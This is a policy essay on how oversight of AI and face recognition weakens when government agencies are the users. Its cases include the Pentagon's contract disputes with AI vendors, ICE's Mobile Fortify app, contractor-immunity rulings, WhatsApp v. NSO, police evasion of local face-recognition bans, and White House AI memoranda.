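OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the February ban. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud and keep its own safety systems. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems shortly before.

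OpenAI's terms covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but relied more heavily on existing law and policy. Its limit on autonomous weapons, for example, applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it without Congress. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed in early 2026. That would prevent later changes from loosening the limit, but the limit would still be only as strict as those rules.

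In September, about seven months after the ban, the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move its classified work from Anthropic's models to others. A leading vendor's refusal can therefore slow the government down. In this case it also made the disputed terms public, but it didn't leave the Pentagon without a supplier.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is an earlier example. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to help analysts identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

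The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir became the most prominent, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Maven also expanded from studying video to helping commanders find and select targets. Google's decision kept its own engineers off this work, as many of them had asked, but it placed no lasting limit on the military.

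Google also dropped limits it had set on its own conduct, removing its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Five months later it was one of the four AI companies with new Pentagon contracts.

In 2018 Google gave up a small contract, and the government let it leave. Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military under two conditions, and the government tried to exclude it from the wider defence market. A company considering similar conditions now has to weigh the threat of exclusion as well as the lost contract.

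### Can vendors' limits replace law?

Vendors' limits are most useful where no law applies and one company is clearly ahead of its rivals. A company can change its terms in a day, while Congress may take years to regulate a new use. Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity also gave officials a reason to keep negotiating with it after the ban.

But a lead can disappear quickly, and a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If one developer refuses to help with domestic surveillance, an agency can ask another or download an open-weight model without negotiating. A vendor may also be unable to check whether a customer is following its terms, particularly on classified networks. The people under surveillance generally can't enforce a contract between the agency and its supplier, even if they find out about it.

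Release controls further weaken the limits vendors place on government use. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had a large private business, but in June the Commerce Department shut down the company's newest products. The department gave security reasons, and there is no good evidence that it acted because of the contract dispute. Still, a developer that needs one department's approval to sell to the public has a reason to avoid a dispute with another. A statute banning a particular government use would bind the agency regardless of who supplied the model, and wouldn't depend on a company's willingness to risk its business.

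## What oversight is lost when government is the user?

A federal agency has more official overseers than a company does, but most of them can only investigate and recommend, while some of a company's overseers can fine it or make it stop. How much oversight is lost when a use of AI moves to government therefore depends on which of these checks were working before.

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, without telling its customers. The system often flagged the wrong people, and Rite Aid dropped it around the time Reuters exposed it. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

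The commission has no such power over a federal agency. When reporters exposed a face recognition app that US immigration agents carry, the agents kept using it, and their agency planned to give a similar one to local police. But the app became public much sooner than Rite Aid's system, which the company had kept quiet for about eight years. Reporters learned of the app about six weeks after the date on its internal privacy form. They then obtained the form through a public records request, which can't be used to get documents from a pharmacy chain.

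### The checks compared

The table covers a store and an American federal agency that use the same face recognition product, and a contractor that runs it for the agency.

| Check | Store | Federal agency | Agency, if the work is classified | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can fine it or ban the practice | Mostly its own privacy and civil rights staff | Only staff with clearance | Often the same regulators as the store |
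| Lawsuit for damages | Possible if it broke a law that lets people sue | Only where Congress has agreed to it | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Possible, unless it did what the agency lawfully told it to do |
| Customers who leave | Can shop elsewhere | Nobody can choose another immigration service | No effect | Only its other customers |
| Outside evaluators | If the store or a law lets them in | If the agency lets them in | Need clearance, and may not be able to publish | Need the agency's consent |
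| Legislature | Can hold hearings and pass laws | Also controls the budget | Works through closed committees | Can hold hearings or stop the funding |
| Inspectors general and auditors | None | Can demand documents and publish findings | Can investigate, but may not be able to publish | Can examine work under the contract |
| Public records law | Doesn't apply | Applies, with exceptions | Mostly doesn't apply | Covers only records the agency holds or controls |
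| Constitutional rights | Don't apply | Apply | Apply, but people may never learn that they have a claim | Apply in some cases |

The press can investigate all of them, but for classified work it depends on leaks, and the people who leak risk prison.

Secrecy most weakens the checks that ordinary people can start. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to. Secrecy weakens official checks less. Members of the intelligence committees can read classified reports, although they can't tell voters what is in them. An inspector general, the watchdog inside a department, can investigate secret programmes. The defence and homeland security secretaries can stop such an investigation to protect national security, but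 they must tell Congress if they do.

### Where government is the better-supervised user

For unclassified work, an agency may be much easier to examine than a company. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) audited face recognition at airport checkpoints in 2026. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, reported that a vendor could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency knowing. Cope and Ladun (2026) used the inspector general's published summary of the findings to criticise the programme in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*. No public auditor would have been responsible for looking for the same mistake at an airline's own boarding gates.

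Criminal courts are another check on police use of face recognition that mostly doesn't apply to shops. When police arrest someone because of a face match, the defendant can challenge the evidence before a judge, at least if the prosecution discloses the match. A shopper whom a guard wrongly throws out gets no hearing.

Still, auditors can't force an agency to change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made seven recommendations to DHS after a review that covered ICE's body cameras. DHS accepted six and rejected the one that called for further controls, such as cameras that switch on automatically, according to *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning* (Kimery, 2026).

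Agencies' inspections of their own work can also be misleading. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that more immigration detention centres were receiving the top inspection rating while deaths in ICE custody were rising (reported in Newhouse, 2026, *‘Life-and-death implications’*). Deaths might have risen partly because ICE was holding more people, but the ratings evidently gave little warning. GAO's *Immigration Detention* (November 2026) also raised questions about changes to these inspections.

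### How public bodies behave under the same rules

The best evidence on whether governments regulate other governments well comes from pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same federal law. It covers 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities (89% public) under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

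Public facilities might break more rules because they are larger or older, or serve poorer places. The two political scientists therefore estimated a model of roughly this form:

violations this year = effect of public ownership + facility characteristics + past enforcement + past violations + state and year effects

The model's variables included facility size, the source of the water for utilities, and local poverty, income and unemployment. A second model, limited to facilities that had broken the rules, tested whether regulators punished public and private owners equally.

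| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a high-priority clean air violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
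| A fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but fairly small. About 11% of power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so 9% more amounts to about one extra facility in every hundred. The evidence on penalties is weaker, since only the difference in fines was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That may be because a town incinerator and a private aluminium smelter have too little in common to compare.

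Their explanation is political. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public one has to persuade elected officials to raise rates or taxes. Public bodies also have less to fear from penalties. A regulator can threaten to close a private plant, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't realistically shut down the US Navy, and a city's fines are paid by the same taxpayers the regulator is meant to protect. Public bodies can also appeal to friendly politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got an exemption from Congress.

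Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions privatising the facilities as one remedy, along with stronger incentives and more help for public bodies that struggle to comply.

These results support the claim that oversight is weaker when government is the user, though they come from a setting that favours oversight. The law set the same standards for public and private owners, an outside regulator enforced them, and anyone could look up the violations. Few government uses of AI have any of these safeguards. The study is also weak evidence about security agencies, because most of the public bodies in it were local, with only 15 federal power plants and 49 federal hospitals.

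### The nuclear weapons complex

For most of the cold war, the federal government's nuclear weapons plants had no outside regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, owned the plants, hired contractors to run them and set their safety and environmental rules, largely in secret. The department argued that the federal hazardous waste law didn't cover its weapons work, until a court in Tennessee ruled in 1984 that it did.

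In June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Rockwell was easier to punish than the Department of Energy, which prosecutors didn't charge even though it owned the plant and had supervised the company throughout.

States had trouble fining the department too. In April 1992, in a case about a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't fine federal agencies for past violations of the clean water and hazardous waste laws, because Congress had never clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such fines. That October, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites under hazardous waste law and confirmed that the EPA could issue orders against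 them. For three years, though, the Energy Department couldn't be fined for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because there was nowhere to treat much of it. The act didn't allow fines against the department under the clean water law.

The department still regulates nuclear safety at most of its own sites. An independent board that Congress set up in 1988 can inspect the weapons plants and publish recommendations, but it can't fine anyone. The cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars more. Self-regulation was probably not the only cause of the pollution, since private chemical companies also polluted heavily in the same decades. But private companies had to answer to state inspectors years before the weapons plants did, and secrecy helped the plants delay that oversight.

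### When a contractor shares the government's protection

People can't sue the federal government unless Congress has allowed it, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress has allowed many negligence claims and some wrongful arrest claims, but a judge decides them without a jury and can't award punitive damages. A private user of AI, such as a store, has none of this protection, though an AI company that works for government may have some.

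The main rule comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction*, a 1940 case about a company that built dikes in the Missouri River for the government. The river then washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had only carried it out. A 1988 decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects makers of military equipment from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

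GEO Group, which runs detention centres for ICE, sought a stronger version of the *Yearsley* rule. Detainees at its Colorado centre had sued, saying that GEO forced them to work unpaid or for a dollar a day. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reports that the trial judge refused to dismiss the case after finding that ICE hadn't explicitly required the labour policies. GEO wanted to appeal immediately.

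In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICE contractor could not appeal immediately. Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal* that the Court reached this decision because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence, not an immunity. An immunity would spare a contractor a trial even if it had broken the law. With only a defence, it has to argue in court that it did nothing unlawful. The federal government had sided with the detainees against its own contractor, as FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes.

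GEO may still win, but for oversight the trial matters almost as much as the result. A company that can't get out of a lawsuit early usually has to hand over documents and let its managers be questioned, which gives the detainees more information than any records law would have.

Two months later, the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from lawsuits over their conduct in war zones. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, was wounded in 2016 when a man who worked for the contractor Fluor blew himself up on an American base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued Fluor, alleging that it had supervised the man badly. The Court ruled 6–3 that the suit could go ahead, reasoning that the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue, so Fluor couldn't treat it as the government's own.

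The three dissenting judges warned that such trials could expose sensitive documents and interfere with the government's ability to fight wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could reverse the decision by statute. Congress has already shielded contractors who worked on atomic weapons tests by statute.

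The majority also said that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other private companies unless a statute says otherwise. If so, a state that exempts federal contractors from its AI law is often doing so by choice rather than because the Constitution requires it.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

NSO, the Israeli spyware maker that says it sells only to governments, claimed the immunity of foreign states after WhatsApp sued it in 2019 for hacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users, arguing that it had been working for foreign governments, which it didn't name. A federal appeals court rejected this claim in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (Forrest, 2021). As UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* explains, the court held that a federal statute determines which bodies can claim a foreign state's immunity and that a private company isn't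 one of them.

NSO then argued that much of the evidence, including the code of its Pegasus spyware, consisted of state secrets that it couldn't legally produce in the United States. According to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, NSO lost that dispute too and had to hand over evidence.

In December 2024 the trial judge found NSO liable. The following May a jury awarded just over $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2025 the judge permanently barred NSO from hacking WhatsApp, although NSO had said such an order could put it out of business. The judge also cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. NSO has appealed all of these rulings, and both sides were still filing arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

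The lawsuit against NSO is the clearest example of a private suit reaching a company that works only for governments. It was unusual because the plaintiff was one of the richest companies in the world and NSO had sent its spyware through that company's own servers. The governments that chose the targets weren't defendants. A company that hacked phones for the FBI would be in a stronger position than NSO, because the American hacking law exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work.

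### What the rulings mean for an AI supplier

Suppose a face recognition app misidentifies a citizen as someone the government has ordered deported, and a federal agent detains the citizen as a result. If the agency had lawfully told the supplier to accept weaker matches, the supplier could defend itself by saying it followed instructions. If the supplier chose the setting itself, or skipped an accuracy test its contract required, it would have much less protection under the 2026 rulings.

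The *Boyle* rule would probably be hard to use for a general-purpose AI model, because the developer designs the model for the whole market before any agency orders it. A supplier could try to qualify by having officials approve a detailed specification for a military version.

The injured person would still need a law that the supplier had broken, and there may not be one. The supplier could argue that the harm came from the agent, who trusted the match too much. The agent's employer could reply that its choice of software was a policy decision, which the law on suing the government protects. The Supreme Court has continued to allow claims against contractors, but hasn't created any new ones.

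### The immigration agents' app

When an agent points a phone at someone's face, the Mobile Fortify app searches government databases and returns the person's details, including whether they have a deportation order. ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), developed the app and holds the contract with its supplier, NEC. ICE says it isn't a direct customer, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*. No rule on private companies seems to have prompted the app, so it is evidence about oversight, not about whether regulation pushes capabilities toward the state.

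DHS didn't announce its face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025 from leaked emails, and later obtained an internal document through a records request. The site's article *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* used that document to report that people may not decline a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) drew on federal records to establish the size of the image collection and to report that agents had used the technology on American protesters.

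The document 404 Media obtained was a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that officials fill in to find out whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that DHS policy treats the form as a first screening, not final approval. According to the May 2025 form for Mobile Fortify, the app needed a full assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing paperwork was enough.

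The privacy group EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations objected to this in a letter to the department's chief privacy officer. One of the older assessments the officers relied on covers people ICE is already investigating or trying to deport, but agents can use Mobile Fortify on anyone they meet. The groups also complained that ICE apparently let agents treat a match as final proof of immigration status, even against other evidence. CBP checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

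Two bodies that might have intervened were weak by then. DHS had dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil rights office in March 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had lacked a quorum since January, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

A third review was still unfinished months after agents began scanning people. In the department's public list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, CBP said it had enough monitoring in place for the app. ICE said it was still developing its monitoring and would identify the app's possible effects in a future assessment. ICE hadn't necessarily missed a deadline, because White House rules gave agencies until April 2026 to finish such assessments.

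GAO checked the DHS AI inventory in February and found the information that the rules require. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the entries contain little about how well the immigration tools perform. An agency can therefore pass this kind of audit without anyone learning how often its app is wrong.

Members of a congressional committee also demanded to know the legal basis for using the app inside the country, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*. The programme kept growing despite this scrutiny. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported in June on a plan to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, although Mobile Fortify had already made mistakes. Some local officers had access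 by the middle of that month, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

The public learned a good deal about Mobile Fortify, mostly through leaks and records requests, while the people who could have delayed it had left, lacked a quorum or approved it. A private security company that scanned strangers' faces on a Chicago street without written consent would have risked lawsuits under the Illinois biometrics law, but it would have had no duty to give a reporter the form.

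### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI developers have recently given outsiders a degree of access that is rare in the public or private sector. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, roughly the access its own staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says they can publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

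The comparison with banks overstates the AI evaluators' power. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't turn them away. The AI evaluators are there because the companies invited them, and they can't block a release. Public evaluators often lack such power too. In a survey of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the official bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

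No similar arrangement is publicly known for the classified networks where the Pentagon runs commercial models. OpenAI has said that it keeps its own safety systems in place there, but outsiders cannot check how well they work. The Pentagon's independent testing office reports to Congress on major weapons and other systems, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask about classified AI and may already be doing so.

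An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can study a model before it goes to the Pentagon, and that covers part of the risk. A model that is good at breaking into computers will also be good at it on a classified network. But the evaluator won't see which computers an agency uses it to attack, or whose messages an analyst asks it to summarise. For surveillance and targeting, those choices matter more than the model's general abilities.

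In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) also criticized AI policy for concentrating on whether models might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and neglecting the intelligence and targeting work that armed forces were already doing with AI. President Biden's reporting rules, since revoked, applied only to models above a threshold of computing power that almost no model had reached by 2024, so in practice they did not cover the military's use of existing models.

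### Rules that nobody outside can see

It is hard to measure how much oversight is lost, because outsiders often can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. In 2023 DHS issued a directive that barred enforcement actions based solely on a face match. The 25 organisations that wrote about Mobile Fortify had to ask the department whether the directive was still its policy. The right remedy depends on whether agents were ignoring a directive still in force, or officials had replaced it with an unpublished rule or dropped it altogether.

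Schwab and colleagues could record the absence of a rule as a finding because they were looking for laws and official guidance, which governments normally publish. That method doesn't work for a classified programme, because the rules may be secret too. Suppose a researcher lists ten ways an agency uses AI and finds published rules for four of them. The other six may have secret rules or none, so the true share is between 40% and 100%. If a company has published rules for seven of the same ten uses, the researcher can't tell whether the agency or the company is more tightly controlled.

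Records requests can help a little in finding out whether an agency has a rule. If the agency searches properly and reports that it has no such document, that is some evidence that there is no rule. But agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which is not evidence either way. Lawsuits, declassified files and inspector general reports sometimes settle the question, usually years later.

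In 2006, for example, a secret court began allowing the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records on the condition that analysts search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that an automated system had been checking new records against thousands of numbers that didn't meet this standard. The court tightened its supervision, but the public learned of the rule and the violations only after a leak in 2013. A careful outsider in 2008 would have wrongly concluded that there was no rule, but would have been right to suspect that the agency was searching more widely than it should.

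## Would binding government too stop the movement?

Several American cities restrict face recognition by their own police but leave shops, landlords and other private users free to use it, the reverse of a private-only rule. If capabilities move to whoever a rule doesn't cover, these laws should have pushed police searches toward private companies or other public agencies. Some searches have moved this way, though the best-documented cases are small.

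### Searches by the police next door

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the ban didn't affect federal agents at airports and ports, or personal and business use. The ordinance also forbids city departments to use information that others obtained through face recognition, so officers can't lawfully ask another force to run a search for them.

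Some officers asked outside agencies for facial recognition searches despite the bans. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had requested at least five such searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Techdirt noted that this count came from the department's own summary to the board of supervisors. The police admitted six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reported that officers in Austin, Texas, had made at least 13 such requests since 2020, some of which seem to have produced matches.

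The department's admission is good evidence that officers evaded the ban, but it doesn't reliably show how often, because an officer who phones a colleague in a neighbouring town may leave no record. PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024) explained that the Post had to rely on public records requests and anonymous sources. Secure Justice, a nonprofit that sued the San Francisco police in July 2024, alleges many more violations (KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024)).

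Even ten times the admitted number would be small compared with the thousands of Clearview searches that public bodies in Illinois had run by early 2020. San Francisco's police had stopped testing their own face recognition in 2017, so the ban removed little existing use. Officers who had no system of their own might have asked neighbouring agencies for help even without the ban.

These searches went to other police forces, so a rule on private companies would not have stopped them. A statewide ban on police use might have stopped them. But San Francisco's ordinance already prohibited the requests, and its main problem was a lack of enforcement.

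### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans is a better example of police surveillance in private hands. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that a 2022 ordinance let officers use face recognition only for searches in specific violent crime cases. Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, operated more than 200 face recognition cameras on businesses and homes. When a camera spotted someone on a watch list, the network sent officers a live alert.

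Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reported that the police paused the arrangement in April 2025, after using information from the network for at least two years. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said the alerts might violate the ordinance. The city council then considered a proposal to allow live face recognition, but its sponsor withdrew it in August (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)).

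The scale is much larger than in San Francisco, because a live network scans everyone who walks past. The cause is less clear. The ACLU dates the police's reliance on the network to 2023, the year after the ordinance, as we would expect if officers wanted a way around it. But Axios notes that New Orleans police had used face recognition for years before 2022, when the city didn't allow it at all, so they hadn't needed a private partner to get around the earlier rule. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) attributes the camera network to private initiative and political inaction. The ordinance may have given officers a reason to rely on Project NOLA's cameras, but it doesn't explain why the cameras were there.

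The arrangement weakened oversight. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* pointed out that public records laws don't apply to Project NOLA. A resident could therefore ask the police for emails about an alert but couldn't demand the network's error rate. Bolts reported fears that federal immigration agents might gain access to the system. Kirkpatrick considers live face recognition a valuable tool, but told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise" (WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*).

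### Buying location data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Data brokers collect similar records from ordinary phone apps and sell them to anyone who pays. American agencies have bought these records without a warrant, reasoning that buying data on the open market is not a search.

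Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared these purchases to the New Orleans cameras. According to the university's Tech Policy Lab, Calo worried that surveillance by people who are not officials would get around the protections that limit the police.

Contract records show that ICE and Customs and Border Protection bought location data, and in 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that both agencies and the Secret Service had used such data without following the department's privacy rules. The evidence that the warrant rule caused the purchases is weaker. The department began buying location data in 2017, a year before *Carpenter*, so the ruling can't have caused the first purchases, though it may have made the brokers' data more valuable.

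Legislators have tried to close this route by restricting government agencies. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Montana passed a similar law for its own agencies in 2025.

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against a seller, announcing an order to stop the data broker Venntel and its parent company from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. But it made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, and Venntel's customers included the Department of Homeland Security. The order therefore left government as one of the few possible buyers of this data.

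### Portland restricts both sides

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances on face recognition. One banned city departments from using it. The other, in effect since January 2021, prohibits private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. If a business breaks the rule, people can sue it for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

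Portland's rule on private users would probably have stopped the Project NOLA cameras on bars and hotels, but not those on private homes. It also stops a shop from running a face search on its own premises as a favour to the police. The rule on police use stops the city from taking over a system that businesses have to abandon. Together the ordinances close the two most obvious ways for face recognition to move between a city's police and its businesses.

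Portland's ordinances don't close the route that San Francisco officers used. The city can't regulate the sheriff of a neighbouring county, the state police or federal agents, and a company outside the city can keep running searches on photographs taken there. Nobody seems to have published a count of searches before and after the ordinances, so there is no evidence yet that Portland's better design works better in practice.

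### Five ways to write a broader rule

Portland comes close to applying one rule to every user, but the same duty can mean different things for different users. Illinois requires a written release before a store scans someone's face, which is reasonable for a customer but unworkable for police looking for a fugitive. A rule worded identically for both would be too weak for the store or too strict for the police. Identical wording also doesn't guarantee equal enforcement, as Konisky and Teodoro found with pollution rules.

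Another approach is to ban making or selling a capability, so that no user can get it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to prohibit the same activities at home, so the ban covers both armies and companies. Yet the Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered it. This is the history behind Buterin's remark about biosecurity, and it suggests that a ban on making something needs a way to check what governments build. For AI, inspectors could look for large data centres, but a face search program can run on far less equipment.

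American policy has mostly been moving away from rules on making AI. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes several proposals from mid-2026 that would regulate how people use AI and leave its construction to the developers. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which covered both developers and deployers, with a narrower one that mostly covers deployers. The newsletter's distinction is a little too neat, because the House draft also contains binding requirements for large frontier developers. But if the trend continues, more rules will depend on who the user is, and legislators will have more chances to exempt government.

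Legislators can also keep an exemption but limit it by purpose and end it when the use changes. The EU's AI Act exempts military and intelligence systems, but the exemption ends when police use them. The New Orleans ordinance similarly allowed face recognition for violent crime and little else. But that limit worked only if someone noticed when police went beyond it, and the city took about two years to stop the live alerts.

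A government agency can quickly attach conditions to its purchases, without a new law for each product. California's review of its agencies' generative AI contracts is one example. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

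But purchase conditions don't apply when an agency gets a tool for free. New Orleans police, for instance, received Project NOLA's alerts without a formal contract. Agencies also write the conditions themselves and can use that power to remove limits on their own conduct, as the Pentagon has done by demanding that its suppliers allow "any lawful use."

Finally, a country can give independent reviewers security clearance. At Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, senior judges must approve most interception warrants before they take effect, and inspectors visit the intelligence agencies. Clearing reviewers in this way would answer much of the complaint that outsiders can't examine classified AI. But reviewers can still depend on what an agency tells them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted to the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without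 the required safeguards. People inside MI5 had known about the problem for several years, while judges approved its warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked.

### What the White House requires of federal agencies

Most American limits on government AI come from the president or the White House, so the executive branch is regulating itself. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum with a framework that barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised rights like free speech, or removing people from the decisions that lead to the use of nuclear weapons. For other uses with serious consequences, the framework required minimum practices such as testing and risk assessment.

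In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI outside national security systems. The first, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. The second, M-25-22, covers purchases and, among other things, tells agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. That would limit the kind of commercial reuse of police data that Beraja and colleagues inferred in China.

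On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Rule | Main requirements for agencies | Who can waive them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Avoid the prohibited uses, and test and assess other high-risk ones | An agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing and assessment duties |
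| M-25-21 | Test and monitor high-impact civilian uses, keep people in charge and offer appeals | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing, with a yearly review |
| NSPM-11 | Adopt AI faster, keep it lawful and controllable, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Agency heads, who may keep using such a company for up to a year |

Nobody outside the executive can enforce any of these rules directly. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right enforceable in court, so anyone harmed by an agency would have to rely on the Constitution or an ordinary statute. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, and auditors can report violations, but the next president can revoke the whole rule with a signature, as Trump did. President Biden's 2023 order on commercial spyware has the same weakness.

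The waiver in NSPM-11 is also unusual because it lets an agency keep working with a company that the memorandum would otherwise exclude, rather than releasing the agency from a limit on surveillance or weapons. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but doesn't have to tell Congress or the public.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's overall effect. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum has no equivalent of the 2024 list of prohibited uses. It also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious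 administration.

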